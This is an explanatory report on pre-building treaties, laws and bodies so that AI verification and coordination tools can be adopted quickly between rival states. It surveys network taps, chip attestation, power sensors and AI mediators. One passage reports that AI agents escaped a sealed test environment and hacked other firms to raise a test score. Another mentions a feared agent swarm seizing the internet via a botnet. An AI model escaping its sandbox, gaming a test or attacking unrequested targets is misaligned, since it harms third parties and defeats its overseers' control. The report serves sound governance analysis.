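# Preparing Institutions and Standby Agreements for the Rapid Adoption of Coordinating AI

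## Why a working tool can wait years to be adopted

Coordinating AI means AI tools, and tools for monitoring AI, that help rival states or companies make and keep agreements. Such a tool might verify that a party is complying with a rule, let two parties share sensitive information safely, or help negotiators find terms. Since 2025, researchers and employees of AI companies have made versions of the argument that governments should prepare for these tools before engineers finish them. Preparing would mean settling early the agreements, legal powers, equipment standards and organisations that the tools will depend on. The case for preparing early is that most coordinating tools work only when all the parties use them, while a single actor can misuse AI without anyone's agreement.

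Suppose two rival states would each give up training a certain kind of AI model if they could be sure the other had too. Engineers then build a device that sits in a data center and shows outsiders that the machines there are not training a forbidden model, without exposing the owner's code or data. The device works, but nobody can use it yet. No treaty defines the forbidden models, and no law requires a private company to let a rival government's equipment into its building. The host country's security service has not checked the device for hidden transmitters, the other side has not checked that its readings are genuine, and neither has inspectors who know how to interpret them. Resolving all this could take the two governments years, and in the meantime each has to assume the other is training forbidden models.

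The device is a tool for verification, the processes by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreed rule. The host is the party whose facility the device monitors, and the inspecting party relies on the results. In a reciprocal deal, each state plays both parts. The adoption gap is the delay between a coordinating tool working and all the necessary parties using it, compared with the time a single actor needs to misuse AI. The comparison matters more than the delay itself, because three years of treaty-making would do little harm if the dangerous misuse were ten years away, while six months could be too long if it were three months away.

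The proposed remedy is pre-building, which means creating rules, powers, standards or bodies before the tool that will use them is ready. Governments can pre-build a standby agreement, for example. The parties settle its main terms in advance, and all or part of it takes effect when a stated condition is met. The two states above could sign a text now that commits each of them to admit the monitoring device within ninety days of a joint technical panel finding it reliable. The panel's finding would be the trigger, and the states would already have settled the question of access.

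### Many consents against one decision

A state or company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and removes little of the danger, because they carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the standard model of this situation, the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from mutual restraint but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer on the forum LessWrong, applies this kind of game theory to the two leading AI powers. Verification changes the incentives, because a party that can see the other side's restraint can make its own conditional on it.

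A verification tool can be slow to adopt because both sides have to accept it, and several bodies within each side can refuse. Suppose a data-center verification device needs four approvals in each of two states: from the negotiators, the legislature, the security service and the company that owns the building. If each approval has an independent 90 percent chance of coming through within a year, the probability that all eight do is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. The risk of misuse, by contrast, grows with the number of actors able to misuse a model. If there are ten, each with an independent 5 percent chance of doing so within the year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

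These figures are invented, and real approvals are not independent. A legislature is more likely to ratify what the security service has endorsed, and if one state refuses, the other tends to refuse too. But with any numbers, adoption has to wait for the slowest party whose approval is needed, while misuse begins as soon as the first reckless actor is ready.

Tools differ in how much consent they need. A foreign ministry can use an AI assistant to prepare its own negotiating position without telling anyone. An AI mediator that reads both sides' confidential limits and proposes a deal can be used only if both sides trust it with that information. A monitoring device also needs physical access to somebody else's property.

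### The steps between a working tool and its use

Five kinds of work separate a finished tool from a tool in service. Much of each can begin before the tool exists.

| Step | What it involves | What can start early | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Agreeing on the rule, the tool's role and the response to a violation | Definitions, rights of access, procedures for disputes | Limits that depend on what the tool can measure |
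| Legal authority | Passing laws that permit inspection and oblige private companies to cooperate | Statutes that refer to approved monitoring equipment in general | Regulations that name a particular device |
| Equipment approval | Certification, the host's assurance that the equipment is safe and reveals no secrets; authentication, the inspecting party's assurance that it is genuine and truthful | Test criteria, choice of laboratories, rules on who may open the device | The tests |
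| Installation | Fitting the equipment at every relevant site | A register of sites; reserving space and power in new buildings | Manufacture and fitting |
| Staffing | Hiring and training inspectors, analysts and technicians | Recruitment, security clearances, exercises with mock equipment | Training on the real device |

Without preparation, these steps run largely in sequence. A legislature has little reason to authorise inspections before anyone has negotiated them, and a laboratory cannot test a device until someone has written the criteria. With preparation, institutions can do the work in the third column while engineers are still developing the tool, so only the work in the last column delays adoption afterwards. The risk is that institutions prepare for the wrong kind of tool. For example, a statute that admits human inspectors for scheduled visits may not help with a sealed box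 that reports continuously.

Legislation is an obvious candidate for an early start. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a full day to say hello. He noted that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

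### From useful applications to "Pacing the Frontier"

An early version of the proposal appeared in March 2025 in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They urged people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) to speed up the AI applications that would help with it. These included coordination tools, such as automated negotiators that could process private information in confidence and AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they saw.

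Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expected the market to supply most valuable applications before long, so a deliberate push might speed up some by only weeks or months, and neglected ones by perhaps years. They thought even the small gains were worth having. When AI is advancing quickly, a short lead can determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it protects against. Most of their methods aim to improve the technology itself, through better training data, better software around the models, and more computing power. To address barriers unrelated to AI, they also recommend ensuring that "key institutions are prepared to adopt important applications quickly".

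They also counted it an advantage that people can usually speed up a good application unilaterally, whereas delaying a harmful one may take consensus. For coordinating AI, this advantage applies only to building the tool. One laboratory can build an AI arms inspector by itself, but it cannot make two governments let it in. If the governments have not prepared, finishing the inspector sooner only means it waits longer to be used. Forethought's essay warns that tools for making commitments could lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to choose correctly. This warning is also relevant to standby agreements, because the parties to them deliberately commit early.

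Sixteen months later, many of the AI industry's senior staff backed a related request. On July 21, 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment and onto the internet. They then hacked at least two other firms, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the count later reached 1,386. The signers included Amodei; chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI and John Schulman of Thinking Machines; Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

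The AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the signatories see a real risk that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and the rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

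In the joint text, the signatories ask for preparation but do not call for an immediate pause. Some of them want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow the race. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, came closest to the idea of pre-building when he wrote of making the tools "before we need them". Sutskever cautioned that a bad implementation can make things worse. The joint text is brief and does not specify which tools to develop, who would decide to use them, or on what evidence.

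### Amodei's three steps

Amodei offered a plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two developments had persuaded him that capabilities should advance more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An extra year or two of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, could in his view greatly reduce the danger. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His three steps need not come strictly in order:

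- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
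- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach arrangements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Each step needs more parties to agree than the last. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, limits across the industry need the agreement of competitors and at least one government, and a global arrangement also needs China's. Embedding evaluators also prepares a little for the later steps, because a company that already houses outside monitors has had to decide what they may see and where they sit. It is doubtful how much of that experience would apply to the later steps, since a company will admit an American nonprofit far more readily than inspectors from a rival state.

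China's government responded within two days to Amodei's September essay, which called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, although TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* attributed both expressions to Beijing. Both the spokesperson and the editorial were responding to the essay and its provisions on China, not to the employees' July statement.

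Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked the same reporters what China's cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to computing power. A government that thinks an agreement is meant to keep it behind has reason to refuse the monitoring device, even if the device works well. Washington was not eager either. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" as he played down the calls for a slowdown.

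At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Amodei's sequel of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moves from promises to law, outlining legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep them short of full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems in a loop), and the fifth element is pacing the frontier itself. Amodei also welcomes White House steps towards an incident-reporting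 hotline with China, a modest preparation that would put the channel in place before an incident.

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a compulsory wait before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is adopting 14 days on its own (Parekh, 2026, citing Reuters). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company's wait could grow over time. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. The difference between the two waiting periods gives a rough idea of the disadvantage of acting alone, since Amodei would have every company accept a delay four to six times as long as the one Anthropic accepts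 while its rivals are under no such obligation.

### Who should write the rules

David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, objects to companies designing their own restraint at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. His most specific criticism is of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had likened to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and backs this with heavy fines. He argues that evaluators invited by Anthropic would either draw industry-level salaries from funders with a stake in the company, or earn a fraction of what the employees around them earn and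 eventually apply for jobs there. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Amodei partly answers this criticism. His first essay already called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, and a statute like the one he outlines in the sequel could provide the compulsion Karpf finds missing. It would not resolve the complaint about authorship, which pre-building makes more serious. In an emergency, legislators are likely to use whatever draft is available, and if only the companies have prepared one, it has a good chance of becoming law. That is a reason for others to prepare drafts too, rather than for everyone to wait. It is hard to see how anyone could exclude the companies entirely, since they own many of the buildings where monitoring devices would have to be installed.

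Others have proposed different starting points. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the United Nations General Assembly take up the verification of frontier AI before the next big jump in capabilities, and that a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition have the power to certify the most dangerous systems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for starting with American regulation and extending it abroad later, although the group's earlier scenario put international coordination first. The American route needs only one government to begin, but it postpones getting China's consent, without which mutual verification cannot start. A General Assembly process would include China from the beginning, but it would also include many other governments whose agreement takes time to win.

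## The tools that might be adopted and how ready they are

Negotiators in talks with China would at first have only simple verification methods. Equipment for checking what a data center is computing is not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. A training pause agreed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on, because outsiders could then tell permitted work from forbidden work.

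Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four checks, and no single tool does all four. The inspecting party needs to know that the host produced its models and outputs the way it claims, and that its models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. It also needs to know that the host has accounted for all the computing in its known data centers, and that nobody is running a hidden data center.

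*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, infrastructure-based and proof-based. The names suggest that oversight covers inspectors and records, infrastructure covers network taps and shared data centers, and proof covers signed reports from chips. In practice the approaches overlap, since a network tap is of little use unless the host later has to prove something about the recorded traffic.

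### Oversight: inspectors, records and insiders

Oversight needs the least new technology. The host declares its data centers and the number of AI chips in each. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start immediately if they granted access to the buildings. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain, which is narrow enough to monitor, than search for secret data centers.

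Counting chips shows only where they are. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors can use compute accounting, in which the host keeps a register of every job and inspectors check the entries and add up the hours. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm a permitted use for 7 million of them, 200,000 remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million. But a state with ten such data centers would have 2 million unexplained hours, enough for that run, and developers are getting better at splitting a training run across many sites. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

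People who work in the industry are another source of evidence. Three of the six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on them: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could set these up with relatively little preparation. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are. A state can gather intelligence without the other side's consent, but third parties have difficulty checking it.

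Hidden data centers remain a problem for every tool that starts from a declared site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, relies on a single analysis showing that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The smallest facility they could detect is unknown, and researchers have done little work on hosts that conceal their sites.

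### Infrastructure: network taps and recomputed samples

Compute accounting depends on the host's own register, so the inspecting party needs a record that the host cannot quietly alter. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to get one from network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Their design would fit existing data centers with 100,000 or more AI chips. The whole process has five steps:

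1. The host routes all traffic between its AI chips and the outside world through the monitoring device.
2. The device removes hiding places for secret messages, such as the exact timing of each packet and the spare fields in its header. It fills some of those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly.
3. It computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but from which nobody can work out the data. Only the hashes go to the inspecting party. An optical splitter on the outgoing line lets the host confirm that nothing else does.
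4. The host keeps the original data.
5. Later, the inspecting party picks hashes at random. The host must supply the matching data to a sealed facility, where computers check them against the hash, run the recorded inputs through the declared model again, and test whether the rules allowed the work. Only the verdict comes out.

The inspecting party can learn a lot from a small sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspecting party checks *k* records at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would reveal misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96 percent probability, however much traffic the data center handles. If only one record in ten thousand is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 27 percent chance of finding a false record, and the inspecting party would need about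 32,000 checks for a 96 percent chance.

Rival states would struggle to agree on a chip to do the hashing, because either might have sabotaged it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique sufficient to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary. Their design does not require both sides to trust the same processor, because each can check the output of the parts it distrusts against its own calculation.

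The device is meant to stop the results of a forbidden computation from leaving the data center through the cables, but it cannot stop the computation itself. Guards and sensors have to make sure that there is no other way out, such as a concealed radio. A model given the same input twice can produce slightly different outputs, which complicates recomputation because a cheat could hide information in the differences.

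Inspectors also need a way to interpret a failed check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a similar system, says a mismatched hash could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The system won't deter cheating if inspectors accept every excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as a violation. The draft therefore calls for tests of how often innocent errors occur, and for an agreed procedure in which the host discloses more and more until the cause is clear. Institutions could write most of that procedure now, before the devices are finished.

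### Infrastructure: power sensors and bandwidth limits

Some methods avoid looking at the data. Training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests) draw power in different patterns, so a sensor on the electricity supply may be able to tell them apart. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a version of this approach for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The method checks declared work against a reference, and the paper also covers cases where that reference is incomplete or corrupt.

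Scher and Thiergart thought that states with large resources could probably fool a power-based classifier, but that the method might work if inspectors had temporary access to the host's code and could record correctly labelled examples. An agreement that uses power sensors would therefore need to give inspectors a supervised period at each site to make the recordings.

Limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can flow, would make forbidden training impractical rather than detect it. Chips training a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are small. A data center could therefore wire its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. Each group could still serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart believe this would require physical access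 and monitoring, but only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code.

Both methods suit a rule that bans training and permits inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, observes that verification researchers are increasingly interested in such a rule, and warns against staking most technical and political effort on it. Confirming that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. The choice of rule affects what parties will sign, because a company gives up far more by stopping training altogether than by staying below a ceiling.

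### Infrastructure: a data center that both sides trust

Recomputation needs a site both parties can trust, because the host will not send its models to the inspecting party's computers and the inspecting party has no reason to believe results from the host's computers. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a neutral data center that both oversee. The host first does its work at its own site, on hardware that produces cryptographic commitments. Like the hashes from a network tap, these fix the data without revealing them. The host later brings the data to the neutral site, where computers confirm that the data match the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

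The arrangement at the neutral site keeps the model hidden from the inspecting party and also keeps the test hidden from the host. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a host that had seen the questions could train its model to pass.

The idea already works on a small scale between friendly organisations. In a demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data from the machine's operator while the chip processes them. Harack thinks the approach could be used at scale today for commercial models. He would not rely on it to guard state secrets, because its designers did not intend it to withstand an attack by the United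 States or China. He proposes the neutral data center to address that weakness, but it would need physical security that both governments accept. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order".

### Proof: reports from chips and from mathematics

If chips could report reliably on themselves, verification would need much less equipment around them. A chip with the right security features holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of which software it is running. The inspecting party can check the signature without entering the building. Baker and colleagues expect that this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any approach, and some of the features are already common because they improve cybersecurity. But anyone who extracts the key can forge the statements. The inspecting party also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and hosts might have to replace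 older, less secure chips.

Location is the simplest fact about a chip to verify. Servers at known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is less than 150 kilometers away. The US government's interest in stopping chip smuggling is driving the development of this tool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on the location, user and use of exported chips that could be in place in about a year, and notes that they could also help monitor an international agreement. According to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers 100,000 GPUs, and the company intends to verify the location of chips at small cloud providers outside the United States.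 Nvidia has given no start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify a country but not a building.

A separate device could do the reporting for chips that lack good security. In FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) designs, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip, and an enclosure may destroy the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the host declared.

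Zero-knowledge proofs would require the least trust in hardware. Such a proof mathematically convinces the inspecting party of one statement, for instance that a declared model produced a certain answer, and reveals nothing else. The working draft on low-trust verification treats these proofs as its "plan B", which would replace recomputation in a sealed facility if they mature enough to be the better choice.

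### How long the remaining work would take

The three main reports on verification agree on the order in which tools could arrive, though their timelines measure different things. Measures that rely on people can start first, followed by devices that attach to existing data centers. Secure chips take longest because manufacturers have to design them and hosts have to buy them.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares what states can verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. States can already verify agreements to pool resources, as well as agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks if the giver accepts the risk of misuse. They cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but Harack and colleagues expect that they could within a few years if they tried hard.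 One scheme for this needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly verified data center for private checks. States cannot now detect AI emergencies from computing activity, though they might be able to after five years. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify by then. These forecasts rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

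Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems but give no overall date for when the tools will be ready. They outline a plausible solution to each problem, but they think a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The remaining work includes designing the taps and sensors, building small computing clusters that both sides can secure, and finding ways to prove from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared job. They drew on 18 expert interviews and considered only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, so their findings may not apply to smaller violations.

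Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the approaches they studied needed years of research. The exception was one version of FlexHEG, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and the technical tools are still not ready. The estimate may still be right, because it assumed that governments would be committed to the project. Estimates like this measure how long the work takes once it is properly funded.

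Smaller cost estimates need the same care. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. That estimate excludes testing the device against hostile experts and installing it everywhere. The working draft sets engineers the goal of building a system that hosts could install in weeks or months for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. According to the draft, the field also lacks skilled people and a shared idea of what to build.

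Greater access can sometimes make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart stress that cruder devices can suffice if a state admits inspectors to its data centers and lets them see code. Negotiators therefore have to ask the host state for more access the longer better devices take to develop.

### Two pilots on real hardware

Two companies have started building verification hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post written after the employees' statement of July 2026, describes both projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method for judging whether a recomputed output is close enough to the original, since the two are never numerically identical. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways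 to wipe a chip's memory so that a host cannot leave undeclared data there.

The other project, at Lucid Computing, focuses on testing monitoring equipment against attack. Lucid has fitted the equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a red team (specialists who try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses) is testing it. A government funds the red team, which controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This independence is valuable because Lucid sells evidence of where an AI model ran, so it has a commercial interest in success. Lucid had fifteen employees when it closed a $13 million funding round in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

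Amodo's post reports no measurements from either pilot. Governments would want to know the rate of false alarms, the slowdown in ordinary work and the proportion of attacks that succeed. Measurements from a single rack would in any case be weak evidence about a site with 100,000 chips. Amodo also says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, since some tools can check many rules and others only one. It gives three examples: that a set of chips is only running inference, that it is serving a specific model which has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Choosing among these is a task the institutions could do now.

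### AI that negotiates, mediates and audits

Besides verifying that parties keep an agreement, coordinating AI might help them reach one. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how automated negotiation could work. Each party tells its own AI delegate what it wants. The delegate reads the background documents, asks the party about anything uncertain, and then talks to a neutral AI mediator. The mediator can receive private information from every party without sharing it with the others. It looks for deals that all the parties would like and sends proposals back through the delegates, and the humans decide whether to accept them.

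Confidentiality helps because negotiators normally hide their limits. Suppose one government would accept a waiting period of up to 90 days between frontier models, and another insists on at least 60. Any figure from 60 to 90 would suit both. If the first claims that it can accept no more than 65 and the second that it needs at least 80, they will find no deal. A mediator that knew the true limits could propose 75. Each party still has an incentive to mislead the mediator, though, since doing so may win it better terms. Forethought notes that, according to impossibility theorems, no system can remove this incentive entirely without giving up many good deals, so designers can only try to make lying rarely worthwhile.

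Forethought also sketches an AI auditor, which comes closer to verification. Two organisations jointly hire it and specify the questions it must answer. It reads all of one side's data, asks for anything that appears to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both, along with how confident it is that nobody misled it. The operator then deletes the data. An AI arbitrator could settle disputes in a similar way, but its rulings would have little force unless courts recognised them or the parties had agreed by contract to follow them.

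These tools vary widely in readiness. Forethought considers AI facilitation of group discussions fairly feasible now and places confidential monitoring last among its six technologies. People can already experiment with automated negotiation in low-stakes settings, but the security that high-stakes talks would need is not possible today. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses. It also warns that the same confidentiality could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

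The best-known experiment in AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in the journal *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on contested public questions. The system drafted statements intended to win the whole group's support, then revised them after members criticised them. In tests with more than 5,000 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. This advantage is modest, and the setting was much easier than diplomacy because participants had no state secrets to protect and agreeing to a statement did not bind them to do anything.

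### What each tool needs from an institution

*How to Catch a GPU* cautions that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may hold back verification before technical limits do. The readiness column below is for use between rival states, which is harder than use between business partners.

| Tool | Readiness | Main unsolved problem | What it needs from an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and job registers | Inspections possible now | Confirming what the chips were doing | Site access; a duty on companies to keep records |
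| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Nearly ready | Loyal or intimidated staff | Legal protection; a safe channel for reports |
| Chip location checks | About a year for export-control versions | Theft of a chip's secret key | An approved method; a register of chips |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests | Obtaining reliable reference recordings; deliberate disguise | Site access, including a supervised recording period |
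| Bandwidth limits | Minor changes to existing technology | Keeping the wiring as agreed | Site access; continuous physical monitoring |
| Network taps with recomputation | Pilot on one rack | Covert channels; outputs that do not repeat exactly | An approved device; site access; a procedure for failed checks |
| Mutually trusted data center | Small demonstration between friendly organisations; a few years for rivals | Security that both governments accept | A shared facility with joint guards and rules |
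| Signed reports from chips | In commercial use; too weak against major powers | Untrusted manufacturers; older chips | An approved chip design; a plan for replacing old chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Immature for this purpose | Making them practical for large AI workloads | A legal status for the proof |
| AI negotiator or mediator | Low-stakes trials possible now | Security; incentives to mislead it | A trusted operator; confidentiality rules |
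| AI auditor or arbitrator | Early prototypes | Detecting false evidence; proving neutrality | A legal status for its findings; access to data |

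## Choosing what to build first when readiness is uncertain

Governments cannot build everything these tools need at once, because negotiators and security-cleared engineers are scarce. Nobody knows which tools will mature first, and expert opinion about what AI rules should require can reverse within a few years. A reversal could leave an inspectorate enforcing a rule that is now considered a mistake. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, recalls that two or three years ago most people in AI safety wanted developers to train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted of them. The emerging view is that developers should leave this research out, because the same papers can teach a model to evade the safeguards they describe.

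Watney, who heads public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, would hedge by building institutions that are useful in many possible futures and can correct their own errors. *Radical Optionality*, an essay Watney quotes, makes a similar case for government capacity in general. To act on this advice, governments need a way to compare particular institutions.

### A procedure for comparing institutions

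*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), shows how such a comparison can work. It started with more than forty policy options for Europe and rated each for urgency, political tractability, difficulty, and likely performance in five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement. It kept the twenty that did well across the futures and flagged any option for which three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular future.

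Verification infrastructure is on the list. CFG considers it essential if the United States and China are racing or negotiating, and less pressing if AI progress slows. CFG also rates the work as very difficult and notes that success depends on both powers accepting it. The longlist drew on CFG's earlier research, so the method is better at comparing familiar options than at finding new ones.

The same approach can rank institutions for coordinating AI if the futures describe which tools mature:

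1. List the candidate institutions, including a small version of each large one.
2. Write down which tools each institution depends on.
3. Estimate its lead time, its cost and its reversibility, meaning how much governments could recover or reuse if the tools never arrive.
4. Describe a handful of technological futures, including one in which no new tool matures.
5. For each institution and each future, compare starting now with waiting.
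6. Choose, and record what evidence would change the choice and when to look for it.

The right time to start setting up an institution depends on how long that will take and when the tool that needs it will be ready. If engineers expect to finish a device in two years and the institution it needs takes three years to set up, governments that start today will be a year late. Harack and colleagues think monitoring hardware outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas new mechanisms inside chips would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. Slow institutions are therefore more likely to delay the external hardware than the new chips.

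The futures are hard to compare because nobody can assign them reliable probabilities. In their introduction to a 2019 textbook, Marchau and colleagues call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely each future is or how to value the results. In the textbook's chapter on robust decision making, Robert Lempert recommends starting from proposed plans instead of a forecast. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, compare the trade-offs and then improve the plan. This method suits rival governments because they can disagree about how fast AI will advance and still agree on a plan that works acceptably under either view.

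### A worked example

Suppose tool A is a network device and tool B is a chip that reports on itself. Officials think there is a 50 percent chance that A matures, a 30 percent chance that B does and a 20 percent chance that neither does. They can set up a general body that can work with either tool, which costs 2 units and yields 6 if A or B matures. Or they can set up a specialised body built around A, which costs 3 and yields 10 if A matures. If B matures instead, the treaty obliges them to spend 4 more on converting the specialised body, and it yields nothing further.

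The expected value of each body is its average result, weighted by the probabilities. This is 0.8 × 6 − 2 = 2.8 for the general body and 0.5 × 10 − 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.8 for the specialised one. The general body has the higher expected value even though the specialised one is much better in the most likely future.

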